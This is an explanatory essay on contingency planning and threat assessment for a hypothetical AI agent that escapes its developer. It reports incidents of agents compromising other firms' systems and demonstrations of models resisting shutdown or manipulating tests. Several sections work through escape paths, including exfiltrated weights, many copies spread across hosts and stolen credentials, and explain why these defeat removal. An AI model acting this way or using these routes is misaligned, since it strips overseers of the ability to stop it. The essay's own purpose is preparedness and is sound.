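# Contingency Planning and Worst-Case Analysis for AI Threats That Do Not Yet Exist

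## What it means to analyse an AI threat that does not yet exist

Contingency planning means deciding in advance who will do what if a harmful event occurs. Worst-case analysis means studying how bad the event could be and which choices would still be sound if it were that bad. Hospitals, armies and flood authorities do both for dangers they know from experience. Governments, AI companies and research institutes now do the same for AI, where many of the dangers under discussion would come from systems that nobody has built.

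Most of this work concerns AI agents, which are programs, usually running on a large language model, that are given a goal and pursue it through many steps, writing code, browsing websites and sending messages with little human help. Loss of control is a constant concern. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, a United Nations scientific panel used the term in September 2026 for a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Partial cases exist. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) says that agents have already broken into other people's computers and broken out of a test environment, but that full escape remains hypothetical.

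System H is an invented example of a hypothetical AI threat. It is an AI agent that can work unsupervised for a month and keep itself running on computers its developer does not control. This description covers what H could do, but not whether anyone will build it or what it would do if built.

### Four statements about System H

An analyst might write any of these sentences about H, and in a meeting they can sound like versions of the same warning:

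- Forecast: "System H will probably exist by 2029."
- If-then prediction: "If System H exists, developers will probably fail to shut it down within a week."
- Threat assessment: "This system intends to escape."
- Contingency plan: "If staff find System H running on outside computers, these people do this."

The forecast is a statement of how probable an event is, given everything now known. Evidence for it would come from trends in what agents can do, from developers' spending and plans, and from the forecaster's past accuracy. The most cited trend is in the "time horizon" published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, but it fits H less well than it seems to. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability, often 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty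 rather than how long an agent runs. An agent with a one-month horizon might take a few days to finish a task that takes a human expert a month, and an agent that runs for a month might spend it on a thousand unrelated one-hour jobs, so forecasters can't read H's arrival date directly from METR's chart.

If 2029 ends without an H, the forecast looks bad, but one miss cannot refute a "probably". It takes a run of such forecasts to show that the forecaster is unreliable. The forecast can help planners decide how much to spend on preparation and how soon, but not what to do when an H appears.

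Whether developers could shut H down within a week depends on detection, authority and the number of places a copy could be running. How long such things take now matters much more here than trend lines, and there is a little evidence on it. By the Hindustan Times' dates, OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July 2026, eight days after its agents had begun to compromise the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This is a single case, and the agents fell short of H, but it bears directly on whether a week is enough. The if-then prediction fails if H appears and its developer switches it off on the second day. If H never appears, the prediction goes untested, since it does not claim that H is coming. It does support fixing whatever would make the shutdown slow.

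"This system intends to escape" is a different sort of claim because it is about a particular system. It is a threat assessment, a judgement that a particular actor or system has, or will have, both the ability and the disposition to do harm. With H there are no logs to read and no system to test. Even when a system exists, overstepping is weak evidence that it intends to escape. *Rogue Chinese bots*, an opinion column in Mint, describes a fleet of agents on Tencent's cloud platform that probed protected systems at a mapping service, apparently to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most visitors use. An assessor who inferred intent to escape from that conduct would have condemned a system for pursuing its task too diligently. Clearing a system that is disposed to escape is at least as serious an error. A sound threat assessment needs evidence about the system it names because it can justify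 isolating, retraining or deleting that system, which is far more than the other statements can justify.

A contingency plan should be judged by whether it works, since it is neither true nor false. It might fail because the engineer on the call list left in March, the hosting company will not act without a court order, or the steps take nine days. The relevant evidence comes from rehearsals, such as the "Day After AGI" exercises run by RAND, an American research institute, and described by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) in *Infinite Potential*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Participants work out a response to an invented national crisis, with someone playing the National Security Advisor. Much of the preparation that a plan supports is worth having even if the threat never appears. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*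 asks which "no regret" investments would benefit societies whether or not a given risk materialises, and reports as a common finding that people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. The page is a short description of a research programme and gives no data for this finding, but the finding is hard to dispute because nobody can negotiate a shutdown agreement with a hosting company in the first hour of an emergency.

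A person can be more confident in some of these statements than in others. Someone might give H a one-in-twenty chance of existing by 2029, feel nearly certain that a developer would bungle the shutdown, and have no view about what H would be disposed to do. That person has good reason to want the plan. Similarly, proof that H will arrive next spring would not be evidence about its intentions.

### Why hypothetical AI is hard to assess

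Forecasters prefer to start from a base rate, the frequency of an event in a class of similar cases. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a 2024 Convergence Analysis essay on existential risks (risks to humanity's survival or future), points out that many questions about advanced AI have no such class. For example, no AI system has yet been capable of a full escape, so there is no base rate to calculate for one.

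Expert opinion and forecasting, the usual substitutes for a record of past events, have done poorly. Convergence Analysis cites a large survey of AI experts whose answers varied widely from person to person and shifted with the wording of the question. It also cites an analysis of a 2019 tournament on AI progress run by the forecasting site Metaculus, which found that the site's predictions only narrowly beat chance. A second analysis, of different questions, found better results, but both concluded that AI questions tend to be harder than most. When the Forecasting Research Institute had subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good forecasting records) debate AI and extinction for months, the two groups' estimates did not converge. These results count mainly against forecasts. An if-then prediction about shutdown has somewhat better support, because analysts can draw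 on what computer-security teams already know about removing intruders.

Listing the possible outcomes is also difficult. Analysts commonly describe a future by setting a handful of variables, such as the number of leading developers or the speed of progress. Convergence Analysis works through two published attempts. Hua and Belfield, who wanted to know whether European competition law would still work as AI develops, used four variables with three values each and one with six, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations. That was already too many to reason through, so they considered the variables one at a time. Kilian and colleagues used 14 variables with 47 values between them, which gave 15,116,544 combinations, and used a computer to reduce these to four. They relied on expert forecasts to judge which combinations were plausible, so the weakness of expert forecasts affects this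 method too. These totals are also a slightly misleading measure of the difficulty, because they leave out any outcome that depends on a variable nobody thought to list.

AI capabilities can also change quickly while a threat is being analysed. In a November 2026 update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours at 13% in March and 35% in October. An analysis of H written in the spring and based on the March figure would have assumed noticeably weaker agents than those OpenAI had by autumn. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, another leading developer, and found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

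Both figures are less certain than they look. OpenAI measured itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings. Naam raises a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents managing much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends would suggest, and that the gap is widening. He may well be right about the level of capability, but a capability can lag the charts and still change a great deal between March and October, and that change makes an analysis of H out of date.

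*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds, later in its title, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported that only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had been timed with people, and that the rest relied on estimates. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the results were mixed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A month of unsupervised work would presumably require a good deal of the kind of judgement needed to design useful evaluations, so progress on coding tasks may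 overstate progress towards H.

Existing systems can also be hard to assess. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes how several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because, even with the models available to examine, they could neither prove nor rule out that the models posed risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

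### Scenario planning

One response to all this is scenario planning, in which a planner describes several plausible futures and asks how a proposed strategy would fare in each, without predicting which will happen. Aalto University's *What are scenarios* compares the set to a wind tunnel. The comparison is a good one because an engineer can test a wing against a gale without forecasting one.

The best-known user of the method is the oil company Shell. Wack (1985), who directed the planning there, describes it in *Scenarios*. An early trial in France combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would liberalise the oil market, to get four futures. The trial was not much use, because combining obvious uncertainties produced obvious and conflicting strategies. When the planners later showed top management a company-wide set of scenarios, it led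 to no strategic thinking or action. The work improved once they separated what was truly uncertain from what past events had already settled. Wack's example is a monsoon on the upper Ganges, where a flood downstream can be predicted days ahead once the rain has fallen. The planners applied this idea to oil by studying the producing countries one by one, and concluded, for instance, that Iran would come to prefer higher prices to higher output. By Wack's account, Shell's managers were prepared for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its date. This is an insider's story about one company, so it is weak evidence that the method works in general. It does show that scenarios can rest on some firm expectations without forecasting when the crisis will come.

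For System H, a planner might combine two uncertainties of this kind. Copies of H are running either at one large hosting company or at dozens of small ones, and the developer notices either within hours or after several weeks. One strategy is to telephone the host and have it cut H off. With one host, this works if detection is quick, but if detection is slow, it works only after H has done whatever harm it did in the meantime. With dozens of hosts, it fails at either speed. The planner now knows, without any forecast for 2029, that faster detection helps little until there are agreements with many hosts. The planner would have missed this by taking the variables one at a time, as Hua and Belfield had to.

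### When readers take the plan for a prediction

People do not always read such work as planners intend it. A plan for a bad event looks like a sign that the planners expect it, and readers who believe that start to treat the plan as a reason to act against AI systems now.

*AI 2027*, a narrative of runaway AI progress, shows how a story about the future can come to be read as a timetable. It was more open to that reading than Shell's scenarios were, because its title includes a date. When METR published its findings on Anthropic, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI) that events were running several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, and a few lines later that "We could stop the labs." He was relying on METR's measurements as well as the scenario, and he allowed that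 the estimates could be wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, said that the explosion in AI capability now seemed set for 2027 after all. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes his remark but notes that many premises behind such warnings remain hotly contested. Naam, who thinks the scenario badly overestimates what agents can do, also judges it as a forecast.

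A milder case is *AI National Security Scenarios*, a special report that describes a range of possible futures and recommends that governments immediately assess and address the most challenging ones, partly because of their "increasing plausibility". Immediate assessment is a modest request, but a set of scenarios cannot show that any of them is becoming more plausible. That claim is a forecast and needs evidence to support it.

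Suppose a developer writes down whom to call if System H turns up on outside computers. A reader might conclude that the developer expects H to get out, then that H will get out, and then that someone should ban month-long agents this year. The call list supports none of these conclusions. The developer hasn't supplied the support they need, which includes a forecast that H will exist, evidence about its disposition, and a comparison of a ban's benefits and drawbacks.

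The same misreading can also leave people unprepared. If writing a plan amounts to predicting the event, an official who thinks H is unlikely has a reason to refuse to write one. If H then happens, the developer's staff will have to search for phone numbers during the emergency.

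## Choosing between a threat assessment and a contingency plan

An official briefing a minister on System H must first decide whether to write a threat assessment or a contingency plan. Intelligence agencies have a standard two-part test for whether something is a threat, and applying it to H shows which document the official can support today.

### Capability times intent

The best-known version of the test comes from J. David Singer, an American political scientist who wrote in 1958 about how governments perceive one another's weapons. Vandepeer (2011), in *Rethinking Threat*, quotes it as an equation:

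Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Capability is what the other side could do, and intent is what it means to do. Singer was describing an existing practice. Vandepeer finds that American and British agencies were assessing the Soviet Union under these two headings in the late 1940s, and that British agencies used them as early as 1928.

Singer multiplied the factors, so "if either one is zero, the threat is zero," as Richard Betts, another political scientist, put it in a line that Vandepeer quotes. Neither a friendly country with a large nuclear arsenal nor a bitter enemy with no means of doing harm counts as a threat. If Singer had added the factors, the friendly country would count as a serious threat because of its arsenal alone.

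Vandepeer adds that analysts do not actually multiply the two factors. Intent has no unit of measurement. If an analyst scored both factors from 0 to 1 anyway, a heavily armed actor with a trace of hostility would get 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A hostile actor with hardly any weapons would get the same score, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, though the two call for quite different policies. The equation is more useful as a check that the analyst has evidence for both factors.

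The analyst has no intent score for H, because the description of H specifies only its capability. If intent could be anywhere from 0 to 1, then capability times intent could be anywhere from zero to the full capability score, so capability alone gives only an upper limit on the threat.

According to Tang's *Fear in International Politics*, there are only two basic positions on how states should handle uncertainty about each other's intentions. One, held by the school called offensive realism, is to assume the worst. In Singer's equation, this means setting intent at 1, which makes the threat equal to the capability. An analyst who treats H this way has assessed only its capability, even if the report is called a threat assessment. Assuming the worst may still be a prudent policy for a state facing a rival army, but as a method of assessment it cannot distinguish a dangerous system from a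 safe one with the same abilities.

### What "intent" could mean for an AI system

Intent is hard to estimate even for governments. Vandepeer cites a comparison of American and British papers from the early Cold War, which found that the two countries agreed about Soviet capabilities but disagreed about Soviet intentions. The Americans had inferred intentions from communist ideology, while the British had examined several factors, including what the Soviet Union did. People who assess AI systems can similarly reason from a theory of what advanced systems would pursue or from the conduct of systems they can observe, but for H they have only the theory.

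The word "intent" is also ambiguous, since it could mean at least three things depending on which actor is meant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies the same equation to AI and recommends asking of any policy proposal whether it treats the relevant actor as humans, humans working with AI, or AI systems themselves.

Intent could mean an operator's instruction. If a criminal tells H to spread across other people's computers, the intent is the criminal's and H supplies the capability. This calls for an ordinary threat assessment of the criminal, and investigators can look for messages, payments and a record of earlier crimes.

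It could mean a learned tendency, a pattern of behaviour produced by training. H might copy itself whenever a task is at risk of interruption, because copying helped it finish tasks during training. Evaluators can measure how often H does this without settling whether it "wants" anything. The agents on Tencent's platform that probed a mapping service for an answer about a zoo may have shown such a tendency.

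Or it could mean a goal that H would pursue by any available route. Most people mean this when they say that a system intends to escape, and it is the hardest to establish.

Testing should distinguish these explanations, at least in principle. If the behaviour comes from an instruction, it should stop when testers withdraw the instruction. If it comes from a tendency, it should persist without the instruction, but only in situations that resemble those in training. If H has a goal, blocking one route should lead it to try others, including routes it has never used. The remedies differ too. A developer can ban an operator and can often train away a tendency, but a system with a goal might behave well while it expects people to be watching.

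The argument that AI systems could come to have dangerous goals rests mostly on what researchers call convergent instrumental goals. Systems with very different aims might adopt the same intermediate strategies, such as avoiding shutdown, because those strategies help with almost any aim. The Federation of American Scientists describes controlled demonstrations in which models with broad goals manipulated the conditions of a test or resisted shutdown. It also reports critics' objections that many of these demonstrations used artificial settings and explicit goal prompts, and that showing a model can behave this way doesn't show that it is likely to do so unprompted. The critics seem right about that. The demonstrations are a good reason not to set intent at zero, but they aren't enough to estimate it, especially for a system that nobody has built.

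Singer's equation also leaves out accidents. In 1962 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which produces the government's central assessments, warned that a mechanical or electrical accident might launch a nuclear missile without any government intending it. The equation scores that event as zero. The AI equivalent would be a faulty backup script that leaves copies of H running on a supplier's machines. Nobody intended it and H has no relevant disposition, but someone still has to find the copies and turn them off.

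The Federation of American Scientists partly addresses this by treating threat as one factor in a formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, where vulnerability means the weaknesses that allow harm. It warns against reading the formula literally because the factors affect one another. For instance, poor oversight is a vulnerability, but it could also allow a powerful enough system to become a threat. An analyst who scores threat and vulnerability separately would miss this connection.

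### The two documents compared

| | Threat assessment | Contingency plan |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this system or actor able and disposed to do harm? | If this event happens, who does what? |
| Evidence | Tests, logs and conduct of the system or actor it names | Drills, response times, contracts, legal powers |
| Probability | Needed, since the assessor infers disposition and should state how confidently | Not needed to write the plan, but useful in setting its budget |
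| What would refute it | Good evidence that the ability or the disposition is absent | Nothing; a failed drill shows that it does not work |
| Users | People with power over the system or its operator | Duty engineers, hosting companies, police, officials |
| Action it supports | Restricting, retraining or deleting that system, or prosecuting its operator | Preparing now, and responding if the event occurs |

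Most of these differences follow from who bears the loss if the author is wrong. A developer that prepares for an H that never arrives loses some staff time and a retainer paid to a hosting company. When a regulator acts on a mistaken threat assessment, the loss falls on the system's developer and users, and possibly on the system itself if it has interests that count. It is reasonable to ask for more evidence before imposing a loss on someone else.

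The probability row is easy to misread. A plan for H on outside computers has the same steps whether the chance of the event is one in five or one in five hundred, so it is equally usable in either case. The forecast becomes relevant when the planner asks for money to rehearse the plan.

### Planning without a named enemy

Armed forces have argued for decades about whether to plan around a particular enemy. In threat-based planning, they choose an adversary, work out how it would fight, and buy what they need to defeat it. NATO planned this way for a Soviet attack across central Europe during the Cold War. The approach makes it fairly clear how much to buy, but it prepares armed forces poorly for a war with a different enemy.

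Capabilities-based planning starts from the planner's own capabilities, rather than the adversary's, which are the ones in Singer's equation. Paul Davis, a RAND researcher who did much to develop the approach, defined it in 2002 as planning under uncertainty to provide capabilities suited to a wide range of challenges and circumstances, within a budget that forces choices. In practice, the planner draws up many varied situations, including some that strain the usual assumptions, tests the current forces against each, and looks for abilities that are repeatedly missing. Threats help shape the situations, but no single threat decides the result. The budget is essential because without it the exercise produces a list of everything that might be nice to have. Critics often complain that even with a budget, planners who name no enemy struggle to say when they have bought enough.

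Military contingency planning is a separate activity, concerned with how to use existing forces. Under American joint doctrine, staffs prepare contingency plans when there is no crisis, for potential threats, catastrophic events and other missions they might have to carry out. Where facts are missing, planners may use assumptions that are logical, realistic and necessary for the planning to continue. When a crisis comes, the staff check these assumptions against what is happening and adapt the plan. A plan for an invasion normally names an enemy, but a contingency plan can also cover an event that involves no enemy, such as an earthquake.

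A threat-based plan for H would concentrate on one developer, its security and its model, and would be of little use if the escaped agent came from a different company. A capabilities-based planner would look for abilities that are missing across many kinds of intrusion, and would probably choose something like being able to find and remove an unwanted program from dozens of hosting companies within a day. That ability would also work against criminals who hijack computers and against foreign spies, so it has value even if H never exists. The contingency plan would then specify who uses it, including in the middle of the night. Capabilities-based planning and contingency planning suit a hypothetical system much better than threat-based planning does.

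### Two CIA techniques for unlikely events

A planner still has to think through what would happen if H appeared. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* collects "structured analytic techniques", which are set procedures meant to help analysts deal with incomplete and ambiguous information and the limits of their own thinking. Two of them suit events that most of an analyst's colleagues consider unlikely.

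"High-Impact/Low-Probability" analysis is for an event that people have dismissed without thinking much about its consequences. Applied to H, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Define the outcome clearly enough to show why it deserves attention. "AI gets out of hand" won't do; "H runs for a week on computers its developer cannot reach, and interrupts hospital services" will.
2. Work out one or more plausible paths to it, as precisely as possible. H might use stolen passwords, or an employee might move it to an outside host to save money.
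3. Add triggers that could change the pace of events, such as a rival's product launch that leads the developer to skip a security review. People from varied backgrounds help here.
4. List for each path the signs that events have begun to follow it, such as large unexplained transfers of data.
5. Identify what could deflect the bad outcome, such as a hosting company that checks the identity of new customers.

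A "What If?" analysis goes further in setting probability aside. The analyst states the prevailing view, then assumes that the unlikely event has already happened and explains how it came about:

1. Assume the event. It is June 2028, and H is running on rented computers in three countries.
2. Choose a triggering event that makes the story believable, such as a contractor's leaked password.
3. Build a chain of argument from the trigger to the outcome, relying on logic where evidence is lacking.
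4. Think backwards, specifying what must have happened at each stage. Somebody or something paid for the computers. Before that, a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) left the developer's network.
5. Look for other paths that end in the same place.
6. List the observable signs of each path, compare the consequences, and check for the signs regularly.

The fourth step is the most productive for H. Working backwards, an analyst soon notices that an agent can appear to run on outside computers in two ways. In the first, its control program is outside but the model still runs on the developer's systems, so the developer can stop the agent by cancelling an access key. In the second, the weights themselves are outside, and the developer has nothing to cancel. Only the second case is H, but staff who discover a runaway agent will not know at first which case they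 have, so the plan's first step should be to find out.

There is little evidence that these techniques improve judgement. In 2016 Artner and colleagues at RAND found that American intelligence agencies strongly encouraged structured techniques but had made little effort to assess whether they improved analysis. The RAND team's preliminary review of a limited sample of intelligence reports found that those using the techniques typically considered a broader range of outcomes and implications. The review was not a controlled experiment, so analysts who chose a structured technique might have thought broadly without it.

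Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock were more critical in a 2018 article, *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence*. They argued that the designers of such techniques treat each bias as if it ran in one direction, so a technique meant to correct overconfidence can make analysts underconfident. They also argued that dividing a judgement into many subjective steps can make it less consistent, because two analysts may differ at every step. Their argument was mainly theoretical, but its first part applies directly to H. An analyst who tries to counter complacency by spending three weeks imagining an escape may well end up thinking an escape is more likely than the evidence warrants.

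This matters less to a contingency planner than to a threat assessor. A planner mostly wants breadth, to avoid missing a path, and breadth is the one benefit for which RAND found some support. A threat assessor needs accuracy about a particular system, which neither technique has been shown to provide.

### "Assume the worst" and "plausibility, not certainty"

Published work on AI emergencies often mixes the language of threats with the methods of contingency planning. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) has a title that reads like Tang's first position, but its advice is different. Chorev and Predd point out that American policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the most challenging forms those forces might take. They call for humility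 and caution in judging rival AI strategies because nobody can know how AI will develop. They say leaders should be ready to adapt their plans whether they are "bullish or bearish" about AI, and should look for practical steps that reduce risk and make the United States more competitive.

None of this requires a view about what any AI system would be disposed to do. Chorev and Predd want the government to assume that bad circumstances may arise, and to prepare for them. The subtitle, "How to Plan for a Tech-Driven Geopolitical Crisis", describes their argument better than the title, which could easily be misread as saying that officials should treat AI systems as hostile.

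*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US government could detect and respond to AI emergencies. It uses five steps: identify a national security threat, describe a plausible scenario, work out how the government could detect it, work out how the government could prevent or respond to it, and look for gaps. The paper applies these steps to loss of control, theft of a powerful model's weights by a foreign actor, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

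Their loss-of-control scenario shows why a contingency plan can be possible when a threat assessment is not. A company has a model that speeds up its AI research tenfold, compared with two or three times for the previous generation. The model sometimes takes steps to deceive people or hack its data centre, but these attempts seem unmotivated, and when asked, it answers as a helpful assistant would. The evaluators do not believe they could tell if it were lying. They cannot estimate its intent, so they cannot finish a threat assessment.

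But Wasil and colleagues still find things to fix. Some worried employees in the scenario don't know whom in government to contact or when anyone would take them seriously. The recommendations include a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies, regular government interviews with company employees, and drills. A hotline would help whether the model turned out to be scheming, malfunctioning or harmless.

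Other recommendations need more support. Wasil and colleagues would place government auditors inside AI companies with privileged access to security information, which would burden those companies even when there is no emergency. They say that scenario analysis is about "*plausibility*, not *certainty*", and that a plausible threat to national security is worth taking seriously. A plausible threat is enough to justify a hotline, but before placing resident auditors, a government would also want to know how plausible the threat is and whether less burdensome measures would be enough, and showing that the threat is plausible does not answer either question.

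### Do planners smuggle in a threat assessment?

A sceptic might call the distinction a pretence. Planners can imagine thousands of events but write plans for only a dozen. They chose H over a runaway chess program, so they must already have judged H more dangerous, and the contingency plan merely hides that judgement.

Sceptics can find some support in Wasil and colleagues, whose scenarios rest on five assumptions, including that AI systems could become agents with goals of their own and that developers may be unable to control those goals. These are partly claims about disposition. It is good practice that the paper lists the assumptions openly and calls them plausible rather than established. But a reader who rejected all five would have much less reason to choose loss of control as a scenario, and Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats would then be considerably less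 likely.

Choosing a contingency requires fewer judgments than a threat assessment does. The planner has to judge that the event is possible, that it would do serious harm, and that preparation would help. War Plan Red, the United States' 1930 plan for a war with Britain, included an invasion of Canada. Officers could draft it without concluding that Britain was inclined to attack. Similarly, a planner can put "unauthorised agent on outside computers" on the list because the event would be hard to reverse, without deciding whether a criminal, a learned tendency or a broken script would cause it.

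The sceptic is right that some planners will hide judgements about an AI system's disposition in their choice of contingencies. To check for this, the planner can write a sentence giving the reason for including each contingency, then delete any claim about what the AI system would want. If the reason still holds, the contingency does not depend on a threat assessment. If it does not, the planner has been relying on one, and should either produce the evidence or label the claim as an assumption. The Federation of American Scientists similarly recommends that policymakers, who cannot avoid assumptions about where AI is heading, make those assumptions explicit enough to test and revise.

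### Which document to write for System H

**Before H exists**, the official should write a contingency plan and the if-then predictions that show where a response would be slow. A threat assessment of H would have to assume its intent or derive it from theory. But if a criminal group is already renting computers under false names and looking for agents to run on them, police can assess that group now and treat H as a tool it might one day acquire. Some developers also make if-then commitments, promising in advance to have certain protections in place if a model reaches a stated capability. Like the contingency plan, these commitments do not require a judgment about the model's disposition.

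**After one measured warning sign**, the official needs both documents, but the threat assessment should be narrow. Suppose testers find that an existing agent, weaker than H, copies itself to a second computer in 3 of 100 trials. Testers usually design such trials to provoke the behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use might be close to zero. If it matched the rate in the trials, 10,000 runs a day would produce about 300 copies. The assessors should therefore repeat the test without the goal prompt, change the instructions, and block the route the agent used, to learn whether it was following an instruction, showing a tendency or pursuing a goal. Their findings would be a threat assessment of that agent in those conditions, not of H, which remains unbuilt, or of other companies' agents.

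The contingency plan should change without waiting for these results. Staff can check that they know how to find a second copy, and rehearse removing one. A developer whose agents have begun to copy themselves should not count on the years of warning that Australian defence planners in 1971 expected of any change in Indonesia's intentions or capability.

**After an incident**, the plan comes first. If staff find H on outside computers, they should contain it before they argue about why it is there, since most of the early steps are the same whatever the cause. They should also preserve the logs as evidence for a threat assessment, which at this stage is more like detective work than forecasting. Vandepeer notes that police use a similar test, "means, motive and opportunity", mainly to identify suspects after an event. Investigators can ask whether an operator gave an instruction, whether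 H had behaved this way in earlier tests, and whether it looked for new routes when staff closed the old ones. The developer should use the findings to decide whether to retrain H, delete it, or report a customer to the police.

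## Writing an if-then prediction

An if-then prediction helps a planner by showing where a response would be slow or would fail. It can do this only if someone can check it, and many warnings about AI are too vague to check. Here is a typical one about System H:

> If a superintelligence like System H gets loose, we won't be able to stop it.

Two experts could agree with this sentence while one imagines a single agent on a rented server and the other imagines a million agents running the power grid. If an incident then lasted four days, neither could tell whether the sentence had been right. The analyst needs to rewrite both the "if" and the "then" and explain what connects them.

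### Describing the system

"Superintelligence" roughly means a system far more capable than any person, and no agreed test shows whether a system qualifies. People can also add abilities to the definition whenever they need them to defend a claim. For example, if someone suggests that a hosting company could cut H off, a defender of the sentence can reply that a superintelligence would have thought of that.

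The analyst should replace the label with results that a tester could obtain. H's two defining abilities might become:

- The agent completes at least half of a fixed set of month-long projects without human help.
- On a sealed test network, it installs its own weights on a fresh machine and resumes work there in at least 8 of 10 trials.

The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, but two analysts who use them will at least be discussing the same system. Developers' if-then commitments need similar thresholds. Neither test measures skill at deceiving people, so if the prediction depends on H fooling the security staff, the analyst has to add that ability and a test for it.

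### Access, numbers, setting and defences

"Gets loose" leaves unclear whether the weights have left the developer's network, so the analyst should state that the copies have their own weights. They also have enough money for a month of hosting, but no way back into the developer's systems. The setting is five commercial hosting companies in three countries. As for defences, the developer has security staff on duty at all hours, the hosts handle complaints as they do now, and nobody has signed a shutdown agreement.

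The number of copies can decide the answer. Suppose that after the first alert the hosts take three days on average to remove a copy, that each copy is equally likely to go at any moment, and that the removals are independent. The chance that a particular copy lasts seven days is then

e^(−7/3) ≈ 0.10

With one copy, the hosts will probably finish in time. With 20 copies, the chance that at least one lasts the week is

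1 − (1 − 0.097)^20 ≈ 0.87

The agent and the hosts are the same in both cases, and no copy has made another. The number is most of what matters here, so an analyst should include it.

### The time window and the consequent

The prediction needs two time limits. The first is an expiry date, since hosts will change their procedures, and the end of 2027 seems reasonable. The second is how long the responders have, which the analyst sets at seven days.

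Whether the prediction holds can depend on when the seven days begin. OpenAI took eight days to detect the Hugging Face incident, so a seven-day deadline counted from the first compromise would have passed before anyone responded. Counting from the first alert tests only the response, so it suits a plan about shutdown.

"We won't be able to stop it" is a poor consequent because nobody can observe an inability. Staff who fail to stop H may have been able to stop it but made mistakes. "At least one copy is still running seven days after the first alert" is much better, though some copies may still be undiscovered then. The analyst can address this by specifying that investigators will settle the question 90 days later from the hosts' billing and machine records, counting any copy that was running at the seven-day mark.

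### What joins the two parts

Armin Grunwald is a German philosopher who works on technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely consequences for people who must make decisions about it. As Grunwald, in *Shaping the present by creating and reflecting futures*, explains, people build pictures of the future from data, known regularities, assumptions and judgements of relevance, and a reader cannot at first see these ingredients in the result. An analyst can make them visible by listing what has to be true for the "then" to follow from the "if". For H the list might be:

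1. Hosts take about three days on average to remove a program after a complaint.
2. The developer cannot find and stop the copies sooner by itself.
3. The copies do not stop on their own, for instance because of a software fault.
4. No government uses exceptional powers, such as ordering a host to disconnect all its customers.

The first is a matter of record, so the analyst can ask the hosts about it. The second is a guess until somebody tries it. Analysts forget the fourth, a prediction about people, more often than the others. None of the four concerns what H wants, so the prediction does not depend on a threat assessment.

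The analyst then has to say what would show the link to be false. A real incident in which the hosts remove every copy within a week would do so, but nobody should have to wait for one. In *The epistemological status and cognitive limits of technology assessment*, Grunwald separates consequences that follow from a machine's design, which researchers can check in a laboratory, from those that depend on circumstances at the time. Laboratory tests can largely settle whether H can start on a fresh machine, but not how long a hosting company takes to answer a complaint on a public holiday.

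A drill can test some of the circumstances. The developer places 20 harmless programs on the hosts' machines and asks for their removal, with permission from each host's management but without warning the staff who handle complaints. If the hosts clear all of them within a week in three successive drills, the first assumption is probably wrong and the prediction has lost its main support. The analyst should then withdraw the prediction or find different support, such as test results showing that the agent moves to new machines faster than hosts can act.

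Grunwald also notes that a prediction is hard to test independently if people act on it. Suppose the developer reads this one, signs agreements with all five hosts, and later clears an infestation in two days. The prediction would look wrong even though the analyst's work was useful. Stating the defences in the "if" part of the prediction solves much of this problem, because it shows that the agreements changed the conditions and the incident therefore did not test the prediction.

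### The finished sentence

> If, before the end of 2027, 20 copies of an agent that passes both tests are running at five commercial hosting companies, each with its own weights and money for a month's service, and if the hosts handle complaints as they do now and have no shutdown agreement with the developer, then at least one copy will probably still be running seven days after the developer's first alert.

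The analyst lists the tests, the assumptions and the method of settling the question below the prediction. A numerical probability would be better than "probably", and an analyst can assign one to this sentence but could hardly have done so for the original.

The new version is uglier and makes a much narrower claim. It does not cover a million agents on the power grid, so an analyst worried about those should write a separate prediction. But it is more useful, because a manager who reads it can see that faster removal by the hosts would help.

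### Kinds of AI prediction and their tests

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a 2014 paper by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, sorts AI predictions into four kinds, each of which needs a different test. The finished if-then sentence belongs to one of these kinds.

Timeline and outcome predictions give a date for a milestone, such as a machine passing the Turing test by 2000. Anyone can check them by waiting. Until the date arrives, the best evidence is how similar predictions have fared, and that record is discouraging. Of the 95 timeline predictions the paper examined, over a third put human-level AI roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts.

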